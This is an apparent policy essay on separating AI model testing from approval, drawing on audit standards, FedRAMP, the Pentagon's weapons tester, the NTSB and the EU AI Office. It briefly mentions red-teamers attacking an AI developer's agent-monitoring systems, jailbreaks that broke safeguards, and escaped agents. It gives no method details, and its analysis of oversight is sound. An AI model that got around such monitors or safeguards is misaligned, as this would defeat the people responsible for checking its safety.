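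Many assessors also sell advice on how to get through the process. They may advise one company and assess another, but they must not assess a service they have advised on. This would prevent the team in the example from testing the repair it designed. The second half of the example would be allowed, since an assessor's report normally includes a recommendation on whether to authorise the service. FedRAMP's staff review the evidence, and each agency's authorizing official decides whether to use the service. Other agencies can reuse the same evidence, which saves a lot of work but also spreads any mistakes.

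The weak point is that companies pay their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when companies can shop around, and compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. The Gujarat trial also supports this argument. Accreditation should catch an incompetent assessor, and perhaps a dishonest one, but it's less likely to catch one who avoids annoying a client.

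Such a system can also fail at a later stage, as in a case that ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2026. FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government work, at the end of 2024, although FedRAMP's reviewers had written that poor documentation left them without confidence in their assessment of the service's security. According to one reviewer, the assessors Microsoft had hired also admitted privately that they struggled to get the information they needed from the company. But agencies were already using the service widely, and refusing it would have been very disruptive.

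The government's reviewers had not advised Microsoft on the design, and they reported their doubts. Keeping the roles apart therefore worked for reporting evidence, but it couldn't stop officials from approving a product the government already depended on. The assessors' private doubts are more worrying, because they suggest that the people with the best access were less frank in their formal reports than in conversation.

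In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new approach, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks and, in its first pilots, no longer required an agency to sponsor the service. Automated evidence leaves less room for a friendly assessor to describe a weak control generously. But it helps little when a company withholds information the assessor needs, which seems to have been the main problem with GCC High.

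### Rules written for AI evaluators

Private evaluators of AI models have started to write their own rules. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* is an invitation to the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations, with a new standard planned for release at the event. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the forum's standard, AEF-1, as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. It reports that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the results. Evaluators must also be free to choose their own methods and criteria for success.

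The last rule is an important addition to the older standards. A developer that chooses the test questions has less need to influence the results. OpenAI, for example, supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5. But a ban on paying by results is a weak safeguard, because a developer can pay the same fee for every report and still hire only the evaluators whose reports it liked.

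Brundage and colleagues go further in their own proposals:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and anyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.
- Audit firms should not depend on one client for a large part of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent, but there are so few frontier developers that AI may need a higher one.
- Firms should keep auditing strictly apart from consulting.
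- People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, should wait for a period before working on their old employer or client.

These rules would disqualify many experts on frontier models, because they hold shares in the companies that make them. The paper therefore suggests letting a developer's recent employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. It acknowledges that the lead auditor might then be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. It argues that this could happen under any rules, and suggests making lead auditors sign their findings. That would help a little, but a signature gives little assurance if the lead auditor doesn't understand the work.

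Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably gain from more auditing. This interest isn't a reason to dismiss the proposals, many of which would make their own work harder. Kalkar and her colleagues, who also work for evaluation organisations, support recusing anyone who owns shares in the evaluated company or has a close relative who does. They would also bar evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

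METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large quantities of free tokens from the companies. If a developer became angry about a report and stopped providing them, METR would keep its income but lose some of its ability to test. CAISI and UK AISI are in much the same position.

Evaluators are also moving into the developers' offices, which creates a different conflict. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making such arrangements continuous and giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. This should help evaluators find problems that outsiders could not see. It also brings them close to the staff whose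 work they criticise, which is a fairly clear case of the GAO's familiarity threat.

Charnock and colleagues deal with part of this by letting evaluators keep editorial control. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would tell readers if the missing details mattered to the conclusions. They also mention cooling-off periods, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. A long enough period could also protect impartiality, since an evaluator who can't join the company soon has less reason to please it.

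State laws are beginning to make some of these ideas mandatory. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. But these laws cover private auditors and wouldn't restrict what CAISI does for the Commerce Secretary.

### The example under each set of rules

| Rules | Do they cover a government tester? | Proposing a repair, then retesting it | Recommending release |
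|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories | If it seeks accreditation | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed as a labelled opinion |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | If it seeks accreditation | Probably forbidden | No specific rule |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type non-A | If it seeks accreditation | Different people must do each job | No specific rule |
| ISO/IEC 17065, certifiers | If it certifies models | Forbidden if it gives consultancy | Allowed, but someone else must decide |
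| ISO/IEC 17011, accreditors | If it accredits other testers | Forbidden | Forbidden as part of such testing |
| GAO's Yellow Book | Only for government audits | Allowed if the developer makes the choices | Allowed if someone else decides |
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | Yes, in the United States | Allowed without a financial interest | Allowed without a financial interest |
| FedRAMP | No, it covers assessors of cloud services | Forbidden | A normal part of the report |
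| Brundage and colleagues' proposals | Possibly, as government bodies could be auditors | Forbidden if it amounts to consulting | No specific rule |

Most of the rules would stop the same person from both designing and testing a repair, and NIST's own rules also forbid assessors of federal systems to assess their own work. Hardly any would stop a tester from telling a minister that a model is ready. This counts against the view that advising on deployment is bad in itself, because professions with long experience of conflicts of interest evidently don't share it. They object when the adviser also makes the decision, has a stake in it or helped to build the product.

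Those conditions are easy to meet in FedRAMP, where a cloud assessor doesn't work for the official who reads her recommendation. They are harder to meet at CAISI, where testers work for the official who reads their recommendations, or at least for his department. The new edition of the inspection standard and the GAO's structural threat come closest to covering this problem, but neither binds CAISI. Section 208 is the only rule in the table that automatically binds CAISI's staff, and it wouldn't cover the problem at all.

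### What CAISI and UK AISI have published

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI seems to have published its own conflict-of-interest rules for testing models. They may well have internal rules, and the general rules for American and British civil servants cover their staff. But outsiders can't tell whether either body separates the people who advise on a safeguard from those who retest it.

The two institutes' international network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has issued guidance for other evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers choosing, designing, running and debugging automated tests. It has no section on conflicts of interest, which is understandable in a technical guide that also leaves out red teaming. Still, its advice to define the aim of a test in advance and record each later change would make it harder for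 testers to adjust the method until they got a convenient result.

Britain has dealt publicly with at least one official's personal conflict of interest. In 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce that became UK AISI. It announced that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. This was sensible, and it shows that a government can hire someone with close ties to the industry and be open about those ties.

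### Which remedy suits which conflict

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and often the first that people suggest. It helps readers decide how far to trust a result, but it leaves the conflict in place and can make advice worse. In 2005 the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough. Some advisers may have felt that exaggerating was fair once people had been warned.

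Disclosure would still be a big improvement at CAISI. A one-sentence disclosure of who helped with Fable 5's new classifier and who tested it would have shown whether the testers were judging their own work.

Recusal, which means keeping a person with a conflict off the case, works very well for conflicts that come from shares, spouses or former employers. It also works for self-review if the institute has somebody else who can do the test, which is easier for UK AISI because it has far more staff than CAISI. In a specialised area such as nuclear weapons, only a few people may understand the questions, and excluding the best one could do more harm than her conflict would. Recusal can't help when the whole department has the conflict, because everyone there has the same boss.

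An internal wall separates two teams in one organisation so that one can advise the developer while the other tests the result. It is a good safeguard against self-review if the testers don't know what the advisers proposed and can report without the advisers' approval. It doesn't protect either team from pressure from above, because if the Commerce Secretary wants a model released, both teams probably know it.

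Rotation is meant to prevent testers from becoming too friendly with the people they test. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't stop false reports, because each new audit firm also depended on the factory for its fee. For AI models, rotation also brings in newcomers who try different attacks, as CISA's red team did. But it takes time to learn how a developer's systems work, so replacing everybody at once would be a mistake.

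A second team of testers can expose problems that the other remedies don't address, including pressure from a minister, as long as the second team isn't under the same pressure. How much it adds depends on how different it is from the first. In the earlier example, a red team has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw on any day, so it misses the flaw 59 per cent of the time in five days. If a second team with the same skills and methods also works for five days, the chance that both miss it falls to 35 per cent, but the first team could have achieved the same by working for ten days. The advantage of a second team over more time for the first is that it may think of attacks the first would never try, and has less reason to stop early or describe a weak result favourably.

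For the Fable 5 retest, a second team inside CAISI would have helped only with self-review. UK AISI would have been a much better choice, because it doesn't answer to the Commerce Secretary. It would have needed access to the same version of the model and permission to say publicly whether it agreed with CAISI, and either Anthropic or the US government could have blocked this.

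## Ways to divide or combine testing and approval

A second team of testers might have settled the doubts about Fable 5's new safeguards. But a government that sets one up has to decide whom the team reports to and what happens when it finds a problem. The Pentagon's weapons tester approves test plans but can only advise on the weapon itself, and American accident investigators have their own agency. The European Union has put testing and enforcement in the same office. Several recent U.S. proposals would use outside assessors and leave the decision to officials or the companies.

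### The Pentagon's weapons tester

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from members of Congress to the Defense Secretary (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Operational testing means trying a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, with the kind of troops who would use it.

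Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the President appoints a civilian as Director without regard to party, and the Senate confirms the choice. The law also gives the Director and staff legal rights that CAISI lacks. They are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director can see any department records the job requires and give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's permission.

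The law also bars the Director from taking over developmental testing, which engineers use to find and fix faults while they are still designing a weapon. The Director may advise the people in charge of those tests. Contractors who helped develop a weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. Under these rules, UK AISI's months of work on OpenAI's biological safeguards would probably count as developmental testing, and someone else would have judged the result.

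Operational tests can't start until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. Afterwards the Director reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. This helps guard against stopping early, because a Director who tested for five days and found nothing would have to tell Congress that five days of testing was adequate.

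Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary and the congressional defence committees receive the report with "precisely the same content". The Secretary can add comments but can't edit it. Until the committees have the report, the department can't make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production, the limited early stage of manufacturing. The Secretary can still buy a weapon that gets a bad report, but the committees that control his budget will have seen the same findings.

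This is sometimes enough to stop a weapon program. In 1985 the new office monitored further tests of the Sergeant York and concluded that the gun did not protect the troops it was supposed to defend. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

However, the rule delays less than it seems. Troops can receive a weapon before the report is ready, provided the Director reports "as soon as practicable" afterwards. "Low-rate" production can also become very large. When the Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, the manufacturer had already delivered nearly 1,000 of them. A similar rule for AI might hold up a general release while the number of "trusted partners" kept growing.

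The armed services have complained that the office demands too much testing. GAO looked into this in 2015 and found that the services had reported significant disputes over 42 (about 9 per cent) of the 454 programmes the office had overseen since 2010.

### The 2025 staff cut

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff to 30. Sources disagree about how large that staff was before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89. An official quoted in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* counted 82 civilians, perhaps because some posts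 were empty. By January 2026 the civilian staff had risen back to 45.

The order also ended contractor support within seven days. One of the contractors, the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the office's test data, and staff struggled to access it for about two months. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more weapons, often in fields they didn't know. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished their tests and the department had cancelled others.

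The deputy directors also lost their senior rank, which, according to Military Times, had put them roughly level with a two-star general. This matters because a mid-ranking civil servant will find it much harder to tell a general that his tank isn't ready.

Hegseth made these changes without altering any of the Director's legal powers. The law already required "sufficient professional staff", but this evidently didn't prevent the changes. Congress responded by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office. A later text of the law, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*, also lets the Director hire federally funded research centres, but only if the Secretary provides the funds.

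The members of Congress also complained that, by the end of July 2026, all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. They called on the department to restore the reports and said Congress had always intended the public to have them. The statute requires the Director to send an unclassified version to Congress but does not mention a website. A similar law for AI testers should explicitly require publication.

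Hegseth said that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cut to save $300 million a year. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, and troops are indeed also in danger while they wait for a weapon. GAO found a higher risk that faults would go unrecorded, but it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault. But Senator Warren's office complained in a letter that the department had not justified the cut a year after making it.

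Many new weapons now also go through a faster buying route, called the middle tier of acquisition, which the statute does not explicitly cover. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests. An AI law that required a report before "general release" would have the same loophole if developers could call every launch a preview.

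### UK AISI's legal position

UK AISI is also an adviser without a veto, but no Act of Parliament sets out its duties. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could shrink it, merge it or stop its publications without a change in the law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation would make the developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers. Parliament has not passed such a law.

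When UK AISI reports a bad finding, the developer decides what, if anything, to do about it. The institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, and OpenAI fixed what it could and released the model. Still, Transformer judges that the institute has more influence across the UK government than CAISI has in the US government, because it works with other agencies and its work informs other regulators' rules.

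Political support seems to matter more than law in the short run. The Pentagon's tester lost most of its civilian staff within months despite having one of the strongest statutes of its kind, while UK AISI has done well so far without a statute. But the Pentagon tester's statute gave Congress a legal standard to compare the cut with, and Congress asked GAO to make that comparison. If a British minister halved UK AISI's staff, members of Parliament could complain, but they couldn't point to a legal duty that the institute could no longer perform.

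### The accident investigators

US accident investigators used to work within the department whose decisions they criticised. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967, it had ties to the new Department of Transportation, which also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that certifies aircraft.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario. The cabin floor partly collapsed onto the control cables, but the crew managed to land. The NTSB advised the FAA to require a better lock, and vents that would protect the floor if a door failed again. The head of the FAA instead reached an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which asked airlines to make changes voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The factory's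 records showed that the door had been modified, but workers had not finished the modifications.

The investigators had found the flaw and proposed a sensible repair, but the regulator had not made anyone carry it out. At the end of 1974, Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation but left regulation, including the power to ground aircraft, with the FAA.

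In the Act, Congress explained that the board has to review the work of other agencies and may have to criticise them, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency". CAISI lacks that independence. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, an honest review might have found that Anthropic's safeguards were weak or that the department had overreacted. If the department had overreacted, CAISI would have had to tell its own superiors so.

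Congress also requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days and to give reasons for rejecting any of them. The board sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, so lawmakers can see what the President has cut. Its members serve fixed terms, and no more than three of the five may come from one party.

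Manufacturers know their aircraft best, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses their knowledge when it investigates accidents. Boeing's engineers can join an investigation as a "party" and help examine the wreckage, but they have no part in determining the probable cause, and lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. An AI tester could similarly let a developer's engineers help with its tests but not decide its findings.

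Separation has limits. The law allows the President to remove a board member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in May 2025 President Trump removed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who then sued. The board also starts most of its work after something has gone wrong, so its design suits investigating an escaped agent or a hospital break-in better than testing a model in the month before its release.

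### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. In 1956 its outside advisers wrote that there was not enough evidence to be confident that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC approved construction anyway and would not release the letter, which people living nearby would surely have wanted to read. A year later Congress established the advisers' committee in law and required it to report publicly on each application. The reactor partly melted in 1966. Nobody was hurt, and the accident doesn't prove that the advisers foresaw that particular fault.

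Doubts about the AEC grew in the early 1970s. Small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core, and at long public hearings some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists said they doubted its cooling rules. The division in charge of developing new reactors also controlled the money for safety research. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave promotion and research to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office.

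When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, it separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The NRC still both evaluates the safety of reactors and licenses them, so the breakup doesn't support separating testing from approval, though people sometimes cite it for that purpose. A similar change for CAISI would mean leaving the Commerce Department, or at least losing the task of defending American companies against foreign regulation.

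The split didn't solve every problem, either. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC still had some of the old promotional attitude. Since then, critics have more often accused it of the opposite, making reactors so slow and expensive to approve that hardly anyone builds them. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

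### One office that tests and enforces

The European Union's AI Act gives testing and enforcement to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code.

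Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law and, where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a measure can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

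These powers solve CAISI's most basic problem, that a developer can stop cooperating. They also don't hold up every launch, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release. The office can talk to the developer before using its powers. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, so somebody outside the Commission may eventually examine the evidence.

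The European Commission tests models, judges the results and imposes the penalties. If it restricted a model and later evidence showed that the model was safe, it would have to admit its own mistake. The Commission also wants more AI companies in Europe, and its AI Office has one unit for safety and another for innovation. Article 92 of the AI Act offers a partial remedy by letting the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must be independent of AI developers, but the Commission selects them and decides what to do with their findings. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well this works.

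China goes further and controls release. Companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must assess them and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency also helps write the rules and can punish companies that break them. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 services. A 2024 technical standard sets unusually exact pass marks. At least 90 per cent of a model's answers to a random sample of test questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

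Setting the marks in advance makes it harder to adjust them for a favoured company, and the limit on refusals discourages excess caution. However, companies can carry out the assessment themselves using questions they wrote, and much of the standard concerns political censorship. The system treats criticism of the government as a safety failure, which shows how much the results depend on what the tester is looking for but tells us little about whether officials can judge a cyber risk fairly while also controlling the launch.

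### Outside assessors and a government decision

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed putting an outside assessor between developers and the agencies that carry out Executive Order 14409. The federation objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it, and that nobody with the relevant expertise can catch the NSA's errors. The Pentagon would choose federally funded research centres to make the assessments, and the agencies would keep the final decision, as in FedRAMP. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

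These centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are a sensible choice in some ways. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. According to the proposal, they also have no stake in the result because they don't depend on AI developers for money.

Federally funded research and development centres depend on the government. They must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The NSA sponsors one of the proposed assessors, the Center for Communications and Computing, so the center would be checking the work of its main customer. It belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had contract work at another of its centres stopped at a week's notice when Hegseth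 cut the weapons-testing office. Staff who remember that could reasonably hesitate to tell the NSA that it has set the wrong threshold, so a centre with a different sponsor would be safer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department that could hire more freely than a government office. Besides measuring and evaluating models, the centre would develop methods to keep American companies the "trusted source for global AI solutions". It would therefore have the same conflict between testing and promotion as CAISI.

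Congress has considered more modest changes. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would write CAISI's current work into law. It also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War or State as alternatives. Energy has supercomputers and nuclear experts, and it doesn't control exports of AI models. War is a customer of the developers and already includes the NSA, so moving CAISI there would replace its current conflicts of interest with new ones.

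The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it at Commerce, where it would license private auditors. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats objected to a clause overriding state laws, which has almost ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, though the two representatives have tried to pass parts of it separately. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department and require developers to take part before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. That duty is much clearer than any in the executive order.

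The states rely more on private auditors and public disclosure. California nearly required audits before Illinois did, but in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers hire outside auditors from 2026. The law he signed the following year only makes large developers publish their safety plans and say how much outside evaluators helped assess their models. A developer can therefore comply even if it used very few outside evaluators, as long as it reports this truthfully.

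### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of protection. The first is a set of controls on models during training and deployment, such as controls to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

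The auditor's findings stay within the company that hired it, and nothing in the published summaries requires the auditor to tell CAISI, Congress or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The pollution auditors in Gujarat worked under stricter rules, since they had to send their reports to the regulator, and many of the reports were still false. The auditor also assesses the company's controls, and a company could have excellent controls on its own agents and still release a model that gives criminals far too much help.

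According to CNA (2026), the companies are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will presumably have to check. This may be useful if the auditors help improve the drafts, but they would then be auditing controls they had helped design, which the GAO's rules would not allow.

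The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump calls it morally binding. It mentions that the government might eventually write the measures into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the administration's Super Intelligence Force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The force could recommend such a law in that report, which is due around 1 February, one day after the deadline for the standards.

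The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the testers may do | Whom they report to | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's weapons tester | Approve test plans, see all records, judge results | Secretary of Defense and Congress | No veto, but full production has to wait for the report |
| UK AISI | Test what developers provide | Ministers and developers | Repairs, if the developer agrees |
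| NTSB | Investigate accidents and demand evidence | The public | A written reply from the Transportation Department within 90 days |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents and access to models | The Commission, which it belongs to | Possible repairs, restrictions, recall or fines |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Assess models at secure research centres | The agencies | A government decision on the model's status |
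| Draft Great American AI Act | Audit developers under a licence | Developers | Recommendations that developers may ignore |
| White House Accord | Check companies' own controls | A committee of the company's board | Repairs, overseen by the committee |

### Why pilots report to NASA

People may tell a tester less if the tester can punish them. Some evidence for this comes from an aviation reporting system that began after a crash in 1974. On 1 December that year, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller had cleared them to do. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

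In 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses and promised not to punish people for most of the mistakes they reported. But pilots and air traffic controllers were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The NASA system opened in April 1976.

NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before the FAA sees a report. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except when they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can usually also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and has now collected around two million.

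This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment would give. The FAA's own programme ran for less than a year, and NASA's version added both stronger confidentiality and a neutral recipient, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Much of the later growth came as pilots got used to the system. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. Still, the FAA's promise of leniency had not been enough by itself, and both the agency and the pilots evidently thought it mattered who received the reports.

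AI testers depend on the same kind of candour. In 2025 Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI a record of its safeguards' known weaknesses, when neither could restrict its models. If a company expected the tester to decide on the launch, it would be more hesitant to share such a record, and an engineer who noticed a strange result late in training might prefer not to write it down. There is no public evidence that developers have told CAISI less since the export controls of June 2026, but their lawyers have very likely discussed doing so.

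The EU demands the information and punishes companies that give false answers. This works well for documents that officials know about, but less well for an engineer's suspicion or an unexplained drop in a test score, because officials can't ask for something they don't know exists. A government could combine legal powers over the company with a confidential channel run by somebody who can't punish the people reporting.

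### Do the roles need joining?

People who want testers to have a say in approval usually cite their expertise, and officials can indeed misread a technical result. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is correct, someone at CAISI could have told the Commerce Department on 12 June that much weaker models could do the same thing. But CAISI's staff could have done this without a say in approval, as long as they were present at the discussion and free to give their opinion. The Pentagon's testing director gives the Secretary frank opinions on weapons without approving any of them.

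Speed is a weaker argument for combining the roles. Testing takes weeks whoever makes the decision, and sending a report to another office adds only minutes. In June the Commerce Department restricted two models in one afternoon, apparently without help from its own testers. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations long before it finishes an investigation. Combining the roles would save more time if the two offices needed different security clearances or repeated each other's work, but sharing staff and laboratories would solve most of those problems.

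The strongest argument for combining testing and approval is that officials can ignore an adviser. The FAA had nearly two years to act on the NTSB's advice about the DC-10's cargo door before a crash near Paris killed 346 people. A body that could have ordered the repair itself might have saved them. It might also have grounded safe aircraft on other occasions, though we can't know how often.

An adviser's findings can still influence decisions if the law makes them hard to ignore. The Pentagon has to wait for a report that Congress will read, and the Transportation Department has to put its reasons in writing. If the FAA had been required to give written reasons in 1972, its head would have had to explain publicly why an informal agreement was good enough. He might have done so and been just as wrong, but he would have taken a much larger personal risk, and airlines and reporters would have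 known about the door.

Testers most need access to the model, freedom to publish, and a right to a reply. The EU gives its testers both strong access rights and the power to punish, but the Pentagon's Director and the NTSB show that a legislature can grant access without the power to approve. Testers with these three powers but no say in approval can more easily admit that they missed something, because they never promised that the product was safe.

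The Pentagon's arrangement would be hard to copy for AI. The Director's report can delay production because the Pentagon is the buyer and makes the decision itself. When OpenAI launches a model, the government officially makes no decision that a report could delay. Congress could require developers to wait for a report, but that would be a form of mandatory review, which the executive order avoids and the companies would probably resist.

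Starting with decisions the government already makes would be easier. A law could require CAISI to send Congress an exact copy of its report to the Commerce Secretary before the department restricts an American model or lifts a restriction. Emergencies would need an exception like the Pentagon's, with the report following as soon as possible. Under this rule, Lutnick could still have shut down Fable 5 on a Friday evening, but CAISI would have had to tell Congress within days what the jailbreak could do and whether it agreed that the model was too dangerous to sell.
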